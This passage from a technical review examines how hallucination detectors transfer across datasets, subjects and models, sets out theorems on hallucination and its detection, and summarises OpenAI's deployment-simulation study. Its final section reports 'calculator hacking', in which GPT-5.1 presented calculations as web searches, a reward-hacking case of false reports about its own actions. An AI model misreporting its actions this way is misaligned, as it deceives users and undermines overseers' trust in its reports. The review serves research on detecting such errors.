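The first three rows show a real transfer loss. On SQuAD, a linear probe trained on the same dataset finds a moderate signal in the activations, while one trained on RAGTruth finds almost none. Probes trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth scored between 0.45 and 0.50 overall. ReDeEP's row is different because the method fails on SQuAD regardless of which dataset its settings come from.

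ReDeEP does score worse when its settings are transferred to Dolly, another dataset of answers based on documents. With Llama 3 8B, it scored 0.62 on Dolly with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth. The drop was much smaller in the other direction, from 0.75 to 0.72 on RAGTruth when the settings came from Dolly. But the task-type rule also scores 0.71 to 0.73 on that model, so ReDeEP may have relied on little besides this shortcut after the transfer.

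Transfer between the three RAGTruth tasks gave less uniform results. With Llama 3 8B, a random forest trained on questions scored 0.74 on other questions. When trained on data-to-text or summaries, it scored 0.63 and 0.61 on questions, so some of the signal carried over. Most other scores across tasks were close to chance, which is 0.5. Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that every method they considered does no better than chance outside its training data, which slightly overstates these results.

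It is hard to tell why the probes failed on SQuAD, because the datasets differ in response length and in what counts as an error, as well as in task. RAGTruth responses are often a paragraph long, and human annotators marked any passage that the source didn't support. SQuAD answers are short, and Llama 3 70B judged them against reference answers.

### Subjects

In 2025, Gao and colleagues reported that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers are enough to predict when it will hallucinate. They found these "H-neurons" using general-knowledge questions. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested whether classifiers based on such neurons also work on other subjects.

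Each neuron in a feed-forward layer produces one number, its activation $a_j$. The layer multiplies this number by a list of weights $w_j$ and adds the result to the representation that it passes on. Vaddi and Vaddi score a neuron's contribution as

$$c_j = a_j \lVert w_j \rVert$$

where $\lVert w_j \rVert$ is the length of the weight list, treated as a vector. A neuron with a large activation but tiny weights changes little and gets a low score. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 such neurons, about 459,000 in all. A logistic regression then predicts errors from all the contributions at once. It works like the linear probe in the previous section, except that the penalty on its own weights $v_j$ is $\lambda \sum_j |v_j|$ instead of a sum of squares. This penalty pushes most of the weights to exactly zero, and the neurons that keep a weight are the H-neurons.

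Vaddi and Vaddi used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions on each of six subjects. For each model, they trained one classifier per subject and tested it on all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject a classifier was trained on and 0.563 on the other subjects. The gap ranged from 0.160 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.294 for Phi-3.5-mini, with no clear trend by model size. Each row of the table is a training subject, and the values are averages over the five models.

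| Trained on | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.86** | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Legal | 0.53 | **0.80** | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Financial | 0.53 | 0.60 | **0.81** | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | **0.80** | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Moral | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | **0.85** | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | **0.59** |

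The code column is weak evidence about transfer, because even classifiers trained on code scored only 0.59 there. In each of the other five columns, classifiers trained on the same kind of data they were tested on scored well above all the others.

I would be wary of calling this a result about hallucination, though, and the report's definition gives the reason.

The classifiers learned to predict wrong answers of any kind. In the financial test, the model labels the sentiment of a sentence from the news. In the moral test, it judges whether an action is wrong, and in the code test, whether a function has a security flaw. A model that calls a sentence neutral when the annotators called it positive has made a mistake but hasn't invented anything. Only the general-knowledge questions, and perhaps the science ones, ask for the kind of fact people usually have in mind when they talk about hallucination.

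The tests also differ in format. The best transfers in the table were between law and science, and a simple explanation may be that both tests are multiple choice. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest a less simple one, that both subjects rely on structured logical reasoning. On Mistral 7B these transfers reached 0.87 and 0.85, nearly as high as the scores from training and testing on the same subject.

Format could explain the worst transfers too. On Nemotron 4B, the classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions, so it ranked right and wrong answers mostly backwards. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that some neurons play opposite roles in the two subjects. But the same classifier scored only 0.56 on code, so it had hardly learned to detect errors there. It may have learned to recognise one of the possible answers instead. If a model says "yes" too often about code and "no" too often about morals,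 a classifier that treats "yes" as a sign of error will score slightly above chance on code and far below chance on moral questions.

The results also don't establish that each subject has its own hallucination neurons. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier on the same data with a different random seed, the two sets of selected neurons had an average overlap of 0.467 (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set). Two sets of 100 neurons with that overlap would share about 64. Switching off the selected neurons changed the hallucination rate by only 0.2 percentage points, so they seem to be correlated with errors but not to cause them. Some test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 answers.

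Azaria and Mitchell's older experiment also suggests that format matters. Their network did fairly well on topics it hadn't trained on, but all six topics used short true or false statements. The models and methods differ too much for a strict comparison, but a change of subject alone may reduce performance less than a change in the format of the questions and answers.

### Models

An operator who switches to a new language model may want to keep the old filter. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) tested a version of this reuse with a detector based on token probabilities. At each token of an answer, HALT takes the log-probabilities of the chosen token and 19 likely alternatives, along with five numbers computed from them, such as the entropy among the alternatives. A small recurrent network, which keeps a running summary as it moves along a sequence, reads these values in both directions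 and gives the answer one score. It can therefore respond to a short burst of uncertainty that an average over the whole answer would hide.

Shapiro and colleagues trained one version of the detector on token probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B and another on token probabilities from Qwen2.5 7B. The labelled answers came from existing datasets, so the researchers fed each answer into Llama or Qwen and recorded the probability of every token. They scored the detectors with macro-F1, which averages the F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for hallucinations with the F1 for correct answers. Random guessing in proportion to the two classes scores 0.507.

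The Llama version scored 0.670 on Llama's probabilities and 0.540 on Qwen's. The Qwen version dropped from 0.627 on Qwen's probabilities to 0.51 on Llama's. The Llama version therefore lost about 80% of its advantage over guessing, and the Qwen version lost nearly all of it.

Both tests used the same answers and changed only the model supplying the probabilities, so new errors can't explain this loss. Models spread their probability differently, so a value that indicates doubt in Llama may be ordinary in Qwen. Part of the drop may also come from the threshold, which affects macro-F1 but not AUROC. Retraining takes minutes on one graphics processor, and an operator can reuse the old labelled answers by running them through the new model. Separate versions for eight models, with 360 million to 70 billion parameters, scored between 0.593 and 0.670.

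The same study includes a test across tasks. HALT trained on four task types (chat, data-to-text, summaries and question answering), and the researchers tested it on six more, including mathematics, code and world knowledge. They compared it with two detectors that use only text. One was a classifier trained on the same data as HALT, and the other was Lettuce, an existing detector trained on RAGTruth. These are average macro-F1 scores over the task types in each group:

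| Detector | Four task types in HALT's training data | Six other task types |
|---|---|---|
| HALT, Llama version | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| HALT, Qwen version | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Text classifier, same training data | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Lettuce | 0.65 | 0.37 |

The Llama version lost very little on the new task types, a far better result than the probes had on SQuAD. But the Qwen version, with the same design, did worse on them than the text classifier. Shapiro and colleagues tuned HALT mainly on the Llama version and selected models using validation data from all ten task types. They acknowledge that this gave HALT some exposure to the six held-out types, although the validation and test examples came from different datasets. The Llama version's score of 0.66 may therefore be somewhat inflated.

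In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) varied the model that wrote the answers and kept the detector's model fixed. Their detector, TokenHD, is a small language model that receives a problem and a solution as text and scores every token. For the training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote two solutions to each of many mathematics problems, and four other models marked passages as wrong. The researchers combined these marks, giving more weight to models whose marks agreed best with those of GPT-5 and o3, which also labelled the test solutions.

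The largest version had an F1 of 0.65 on the tokens of wrong solutions by GPT-4o-mini to problems from Math-500, a standard test. It still performed well on solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5 7B, but its F1 fell to 0.41 on solutions by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Min and colleagues then added Gemini's mathematics solutions to the training data, along with code by both Gemini and GPT-4o-mini.

| Solutions | F1, original training | F1, mixed training |
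|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code (CodeElo) | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code (LiveCodeBench) | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, mathematics | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Gemini, code (CodeElo) | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Gemini, code (LiveCodeBench) | 0.28 | 0.57 |

The low scores on code were mostly a transfer loss, because training on code removed much of the gap. That training also led to more false flags. On correct code by GPT-4o-mini, the share of tokens that TokenHD left unflagged fell from about 99% to 94% or 95%. Adding examples of Gemini's mathematics made almost no difference to the score on it. Its errors may be harder to find from the text, or TokenHD may have needed many more examples. An operator who saw only the original scores, which were 0.41 on both, couldn't have known that new training data would fix the score on code but not the one on Gemini's mathematics.

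Min and colleagues also tried a less resource-intensive remedy by training separate detectors and merging their weights. The best merged detector scored 0.50 on GPT-4o-mini's mathematics, well below the original 0.65, so performance improved on code but fell on the task the detector already did well.

HALT's failure and TokenHD's partial success are compatible. HALT's input is a set of numbers whose meaning depends on the model that supplies them, and the experiment changed that model. TokenHD always processes text with its own network, so switching the model that writes the text changes the wording and the errors but not the network that checks them. HALT could work the same way if an operator always used Llama to score other models' answers, and most of HALT's test answers already came from other models. Gupta and Buscaldi's probe on a second model's activations has the same advantage.

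The type of error probably also affects transfer. A detector that knows some algebra can find a false step from the text alone, whoever wrote it, but the text doesn't reveal that a birthday is invented. TokenHD also did well on physics and finance problems after training only on mathematics, but those answers were worked solutions too. In the comparison between writers, Min and colleagues adjusted the detector each time to leave about 96% of the tokens in correct solutions unflagged. An operator would need some correct answers from the new model to make the same adjustment.

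### Home scores on 17 datasets

The OpenHalDet benchmark shows how much detector scores vary even without transfer to a new dataset. For detectors that need training, Li and colleagues used separate parts of the same dataset for training and testing. The table gives each detector's average AUROC over the datasets for each model. It has 17 rows for 16 detectors because SelfCheckGPT appears in two versions.

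| Detector | Main input | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | model's stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT, similarity | repeated answers | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction | repeated answers | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Lexical similarity | repeated answers | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
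| Perplexity | token probabilities | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Self-evaluation | probability that the model calls its answer true | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| LN-entropy | probabilities of repeated answers | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| SAR | probabilities and similarity of repeated answers | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | meanings of repeated answers | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
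| EigenScore | activations for repeated answers | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Contrast-consistent search | activations | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| HaloScope | activations | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| SAPLMA | activations | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| MIND | activations | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy probe | activations | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| ICR Probe | activations and attention | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
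| PRISM | activations after a special prompt | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

MIND and SAPLMA, both small networks trained on labelled answers, do well on every model. The semantic entropy probe shows why a result on one model is a weak guide to another. It nearly ties for first place on Llama 3.1 8B and is mediocre on Qwen3 8B, even after fresh training. Scores vary more by task, as these results for Llama 3.1 8B show:

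| Task | SAPLMA | MIND | PRISM | Perplexity | SelfCheckGPT, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Answers from documents (RAGTruth) | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Summaries | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Mathematics | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Science theorems | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Code | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
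| Tool calls | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Multilingual questions | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

SAPLMA, trained separately on each task, scores 0.93 on tool calls and 0.67 on summaries. A transfer experiment from tool calls to summaries would therefore show a large drop even if transfer itself caused no loss.

Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's tokens were. It needs no training, so its AUROC on a dataset doesn't depend on where it was developed. On Llama 3.1 8B, it averages 0.73, which is 0.05 below SAPLMA. The probes in the SQuAD experiment lost about 0.17 when transferred, and the neuron classifiers lost 0.22. If losses of that size are typical, perplexity will often do better in a new setting. But it still needs a threshold. In Shapiro and colleagues' experiment, perplexity with one threshold for all ten task types had a macro-F1 of 0.34, compared with 0.327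 for a detector that gives every answer the same label.

Li and colleagues' scores are also somewhat inflated. They used the test labels to decide whether a high score from a detector should mean "hallucination" or "correct", so no AUROC in the benchmark is below 0.5. The same step would turn the neuron classifier's 0.21 on moral questions into 0.79. This step matters most on small datasets. HumanEval, one of the two code datasets, had only 33 test answers for Llama 3.2 3B, so a detector that guessed at random would average about 0.59. HaloScope's results are also doubtful because they are identical to two decimal places for two Llama models on nine datasets.

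### New settings as stand-ins for new patterns

A new subject or model doesn't necessarily bring a new hallucination pattern. Choosing the wrong option is much the same error on a law test as on a science test, so a filter that works on both may not have been tested on a new pattern. New patterns also appear in familiar settings. For example, GPT-5.1 began to present calculations as searches in a product that people were already using for ordinary questions.

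Transfer experiments usually change the correct answers as well as the hallucinations. AUROC compares the two groups, so it can fall because the detector gives low scores to the new errors or because it gives high scores to unfamiliar correct answers. If a new pattern appears in a task the filter already knows, most of the correct answers will look as they did before, so the false alarm rate should hold steady, but recall on the new errors is uncertain. In that case, a 0.2 drop in AUROC measured on a new subject may overstate the problem. It may also understate it, for example if a text-based filter is given false action reports that are worded exactly like true ones.

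TokenHD's transfer from mathematics to code is probably the closest of these experiments to a test on new patterns. GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets of solutions, but a program can fail in ways that have no counterpart in algebra. The detector's F1 fell by about a quarter on one set of code problems and by more than a third on the other, so it still found many errors of kinds it hadn't trained on. However, the correct solutions also changed, so a more direct experiment would keep the model, the tasks and the correct answers the same, remove one pattern from the training data, and measure how many errors of that pattern the filter catches at its original threshold.

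## Mathematical results on errors and their detection

Existing theorems explain why some errors persist and what filter makers can't assume, but they don't settle whether filters must miss new patterns, because their assumptions differ from the conditions in which real filters work. A theorem could in principle settle the question because it covers every case that meets its assumptions, including models that don't exist yet, while a transfer experiment covers only the detectors and data tested.

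### Facts seen once in training

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, asked how often a model would hallucinate under ideal conditions. In their setting, the training text contains no errors, the world doesn't change, and the model writes without a prompt. The facts are arbitrary, meaning that no rule connects them. Their example is who ate what for lunch, where and when, which can't be inferred from other people's lunches.

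The argument starts from an old method, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, for estimating how much a sample has missed. Count the facts that appear exactly once and divide by the size of the sample. Suppose ten posts describe lunches. Four report the same celebrity's lunch, four report another's, and each of the last two describes a lunch that no other post mentions. The estimate is 2/10, so about 20% of future posts should describe a lunch that isn't in the sample. (Ten posts are far too few for a reliable estimate, but training sets are large.)

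A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match real frequencies, as when it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated model of these posts gives roughly 20% of its probability to lunches it has never seen. It can't tell which of them took place, and the false combinations of person, food and place vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to false statements. In a simplified form, the bound holds for at least 99% of training sets:

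$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; M - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $M$ is the share of training facts that appear once, $F$ is the number of true facts, $H$ is the number of possible false ones, and $n$ is the number of training documents. The last two terms are usually tiny. With a billion documents, $7/\sqrt{n}$ is about 0.0002.

The bound also assumes regularity, meaning that after training, every unseen statement is about equally likely to be true. This assumption fails when people eat the same lunch every day, and a model that learns their habits may hallucinate less.

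Kalai and Vempala's bound applies to extrinsic errors on rare facts. They see no statistical reason for models to get arithmetic wrong, because it follows rules, or to get references to publications wrong, because authors and indexes list most papers in several places. Models do invent references, so those errors must have another cause, such as limited capacity. Kalai and Vempala also see no clear statistical argument that a model must contradict a document in its input, since a checker could compare the output with the document and filter out the mistakes.

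### From judging answers to writing them

A later OpenAI paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with two colleagues, covers more kinds of error. It divides plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and then treats the model as a classifier. Half of the test items come from valid training text, and the other half are random members of $E$. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), the share of errors in the model's own writing satisfies

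$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It compares the total probability of the accepted texts under the model with their total probability in the training distribution. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's training score.

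Every error that the classifier accepts has a model probability above $1/|E|$, so if it accepts 10% of the errors, the model writes those errors more than 10% of the time. If the classifier rejects 10% of the valid text, the model gives rejected texts a total probability within $\delta$ of 10%. The valid texts among them account for at most $|V|/|E|$, since each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, and the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because errors and valid texts each make up half of the test.

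A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so $|V|/|E|$ is about 0.005. If the classifier misjudges 10% of the items and $\delta$ is 0.02, at least 17% of the model's answers are wrong.

The same paper proves the result about facts seen once again and extends it to models that answer prompts and sometimes decline. If 20% of 100 million training examples each give a birthday that appears nowhere else, the model's error rate is at least 18% minus $\delta$. At least one calibrated training method achieves an error rate of 20.1%, so the lower bound can't be much higher.

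A model can also err because it is too simple for the task. Older "trigram" models chose each word based only on the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so a trigram model is equally likely to continue either one with "her mind", and likewise with "his mind". Across the two sentences, it is therefore wrong at least half the time.

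These results do not limit a separate filter. A filter with a search tool may find a birthday that was missing from the model's training data. Even a detector that uses only the model's own probabilities can sometimes identify when the model is guessing.

### The option to decline

The lower bounds apply to calibrated models, and a model doesn't have to be calibrated. The OpenAI researchers describe a trivial model that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". The theorem implies that this model is badly calibrated, but that does its users little harm. OpenAI therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

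OpenAI's explanation for why models still guess is that most tests reward it. If a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns none, an answer with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while declining scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers reviewed worked this way. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and charging $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has the expected score

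$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard cut errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer aiming for accuracy would reject it. Once the instructions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

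This shows that scoring rules can change which method looks best. It is weaker evidence that leaderboards cause the hallucinations users encounter, because developers don't optimize for accuracy scores alone. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, for example, often declines to answer.

The option to decline also helps only if models use it at the right times, and their wording is a poor guide to whether they do. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but hedging had an AUROC of only 0.56 as a detector of wrong answers. When a question left out what it referred to, the models usually either asked for clarification or answered as if nothing were missing. Only 5.7% of their answers to such questions mentioned the gap or stated an assumption.

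### Learning from true statements alone

In most cases, a detector cannot learn to recognise false statements from true examples alone, even with unlimited time and computing power. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove this in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*.

In their setup, the true statements form a set $K$, which the detector isn't given. It has a list of candidate sets $L_1, L_2, \dots$, called "languages" in mathematics, one of which is $K$, and it can check whether a statement belongs to any given candidate. The language model under test is represented by the set $G$ of everything it can output, and it hallucinates if $G$ contains anything outside $K$. At each step, the detector receives one more true statement, checks whether some statements are in $G$, and judges whether the model as a whole hallucinates. It succeeds if all its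 verdicts are right from some step onwards, however late that step comes.

Karbasi and colleagues show that a detector can succeed on a list of candidates exactly when a program could identify $K$ in that list from the same examples. A program that knows $K$ can detect errors by comparing $K$ with $G$. To prove the converse, they run the detector on each candidate as if it were a language model. The examples eventually rule out candidates that lack a true statement, and the detector rules out those that contain a false one.

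Dana Angluin found in 1980 that this kind of identification is possible exactly when each language $L$ on the list has a finite "tell-tale" subset, such that no language on the list both contains the subset and lies strictly inside $L$. Few lists meet this condition. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes that even the regular languages, which are among the simplest in computer science, fail it.

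Detection fails in a small example where all possible statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or exactly one is false. The model under test can output every statement. An opponent shows the detector true statements but holds one back. If the detector never reports that the model hallucinates, the opponent holds that statement back for ever. The statement is then the false one, so the model does hallucinate and the detector is wrong. If the detector does report a hallucination, the opponent reveals the statement as true and holds back another. If this goes on for ever, every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true and the detector has been wrong infinitely many times.

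Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which each language consists of the multiples of one number, and appear to be mistaken in stating that no detector can handle it. The smallest number shown so far eventually equals the number whose multiples make up $K$, so a program can identify $K$. Their theorem, which doesn't depend on the example, then implies that a detector can succeed.

In this framework, writing true statements is easier than checking them. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for every countable list of infinite languages, some algorithm eventually outputs only correct strings it hasn't been shown, though it may produce only a vanishingly small part of the language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) extends the question to algorithms that keep making errors at a limited rate, but it covers only generation,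 not detection.

The impossibility result uses a demanding standard of success. A model counts as hallucinating if it makes a single false statement among infinitely many, and the detector must eventually judge every possible model correctly. A filter that catches 90% of false answers would fall far short of this standard but still be useful. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could at least tell when the density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold. Their detector also lacks source documents and token probabilities, which many real detectors use.

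### What labelled errors add

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection becomes possible for every countable list if the detector also receives false statements labelled as false. They take this as support for training with human feedback.

The detector in the proof checks whether the model can output any of the statements labelled false so far. If it can, the detector reports that the model hallucinates, and otherwise that it doesn't. This works because the theorem assumes that every possible statement, true or false, eventually arrives with a correct label, so any false statement the model can output will turn up among those labelled false.

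A filter built this way would be a lookup table. Suppose the only false statement the model can produce describes an invented clinical trial among Norwegian nurses. Until somebody labels that statement as false, the detector reports that the model doesn't hallucinate. The theorem guarantees that the label will eventually come, but not how soon. The guarantee doesn't cover new patterns, because they are by definition missing from the examples used to build the filter.

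Real classifiers can do better than a lookup table, because they generalise. TokenHD found many errors in code after training only on mathematics. But that success depends on unlabelled errors resembling labelled ones, which the theorem does not assume or guarantee. Karbasi and colleagues also leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens if some labels are wrong.

### A ceiling on error in a new setting

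The theory of domain adaptation deals more directly with a filter that moves from one setting to another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter built from current users' email and then given to a new user. Let $S$ be the setting that supplied the training data and $T$ the setting of use. For any classifier $h$ in a chosen family $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear probes on one layer,

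$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\leq\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the shares of answers that $h$ misjudges in each setting. They count both missed hallucinations and false alarms.
- $d(S,T)$ is the distance between the settings. Take two classifiers from $\mathcal{H}$ and measure how often they disagree in $S$ and in $T$. The distance is twice the largest gap between these two rates for any pair.
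- $\lambda$ is the error of the best joint classifier. Of all the classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, take the one whose errors in $S$ and $T$ have the smallest sum, and $\lambda$ is that sum.

Suppose a filter misjudges 5% of answers in training. The two classifiers whose rate of disagreement differs most between $S$ and $T$ disagree on 10% of answers in $S$ and 40% in $T$, so half the distance is 0.30. If $\lambda$ is 0.06, the filter's error rate in use is at most 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.41, or 41%.

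The true error could be 41%, or it could be much lower, such as 2%. The distance depends on the pair of classifiers whose disagreement changes most, and the filter may behave like neither of them. If the new answers are about a different subject, the distance may be large because some classifiers in the family react to subject words, but a filter that ignores those words could work as well as before. A high upper bound therefore means only that the theorem can't guarantee a low error.

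The literature is a little inconsistent about a large $\lambda$. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) concludes that it leaves no guarantees, while *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) concludes that a filter from the old setting "can never be approximately correct" in the new one. The stronger statement is right if the filter does well in training. Since $\lambda$ is the smallest possible sum of the two errors, every classifier in the family satisfies

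$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\geq\; \lambda - \varepsilon_S(h)$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.50 and a training error of 0.05, the error in use is at least 0.45. So one can prove that a filter will fail, using this lower bound rather than the upper bound. The proof requires labelled answers from the new setting, which an operator facing a new pattern doesn't have. It also covers only one family of classifiers, so a different kind of detector might still work in both settings.

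An operator can estimate the distance without labels, but doing so takes a great deal of data. The full theorem adds a term for sampling error. For a linear probe on 4,096 activations, with 100,000 unlabelled answers from each setting, this term alone is about 4, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 260 million answers from each setting.

Even a low upper bound on $\varepsilon_T$ gives little information about how well a filter detects new patterns, because $\varepsilon_T$ averages over all answers and most of them are correct. If 1% of answers are hallucinations, a filter could miss every one of them and still meet a guarantee that its error in use is below 2%.

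### The same filter with a different mix of errors

Recall can fall a long way even if the filter performs exactly as before on each type of error. Suppose it catches 90% of type A errors and 30% of type B. If 80% of hallucinations are type A, its recall is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

If the mix then changes to 30% type A and 70% type B, recall becomes

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.48$$

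Neither type is new to the filter, and nobody has altered the filter, so this is not a transfer loss.

A fall of this size can happen without more errors getting through. The mix can change because type B errors become more common or because the model stops making type A errors. The table shows both cases, starting from 1,000 hallucinations.

| Case | Type A | Type B | Caught | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
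| Original mix | 800 | 200 | 780 | 220 | 78% |
| Same total, more type B | 300 | 700 | 480 | 520 | 48% |
| Better model, fewer type A | 86 | 200 | 137 | 149 | 48% |

In the last row, recall has dropped by 30 percentage points, yet users see about a third fewer undetected errors than at the start. Recall alone can't distinguish this improvement from the deterioration in the row above.

An operator who knows the recall for each type can predict the overall recall for any mix, but has to measure the mix on a random sample of all answers. The flagged answers underrepresent type B errors because the filter catches so few of them. In the original mix, type B makes up 20% of hallucinations but only 8% of those the filter catches. After the change, it makes up 70% of hallucinations and 44% of those caught.

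A filter's recall on a new pattern is unknown, but the pattern's share of all hallucinations limits how far it can lower total recall. If the filter still catches 78% of familiar errors and the new pattern makes up 20% of all hallucinations, total recall is between 62%, if the filter misses every new error, and 82%, if it catches them all.

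## Observation of deployed systems: how often new patterns appear

How much a new pattern can lower a filter's recall depends on how common the pattern becomes. Benchmarks can't show how often new patterns appear or how far they spread, because benchmark makers choose the questions. Measuring this requires records of ordinary use, most of which the companies that run the models keep private. The fullest published account is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, which examined about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

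### Replaying old conversations

Before releasing a model, OpenAI wants to know how it will misbehave and how often. The study's method, deployment simulation, gives old conversations to the new model:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit that searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the list.
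4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each category, and count the replies that fall into it. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same instructions to the model's real replies.

The list for GPT-5.4 had 20 categories. Eleven covered harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the others covered misleading behaviour. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies. For misleading behaviour, it also read the model's reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers.

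These categories are narrower than hallucination. A reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the model's reasoning indicates that the statement isn't true, so the grader doesn't flag a wrong date that the model wrote without any sign of doubt. That is probably one reason GPT-5.4's rate of fabricated facts was only 0.3%, while 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's answers contained a major incorrect claim.

The researchers publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They revised these forecasts afterwards, when they had improved the simulation, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

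### Calculator hacking

In the ChatGPT traffic from these four releases, Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new type of misaligned behaviour, which they call calculator hacking. As mentioned earlier, GPT-5.1 would do a calculation in its browser tool and present it as a search. The result could well be right, so a filter that checked the number against a source would pass this false action report.

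OpenAI classes calculator hacking as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers intended. The cause was therefore a fault in training, which the study doesn't describe in detail. A scoring rule that gave credit for using the browser without checking what the model used it for would be enough to teach this behaviour. The theorems about facts seen once in training could not have predicted it, because the model had all the information it needed to describe its actions correctly.

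The rate of calculator hacking varied widely between models. OpenAI reports that its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behaviour in its comparison of the releases, which would put it above 322 per 100,000 replies, the highest rate in the table below. The rate was 11.0 per 100,000 in GPT-5.2 and 35.2 in GPT-5.4. A developer who collected errors from GPT-5.1 to train a filter would have gathered many examples of a pattern that had almost disappeared a month later.

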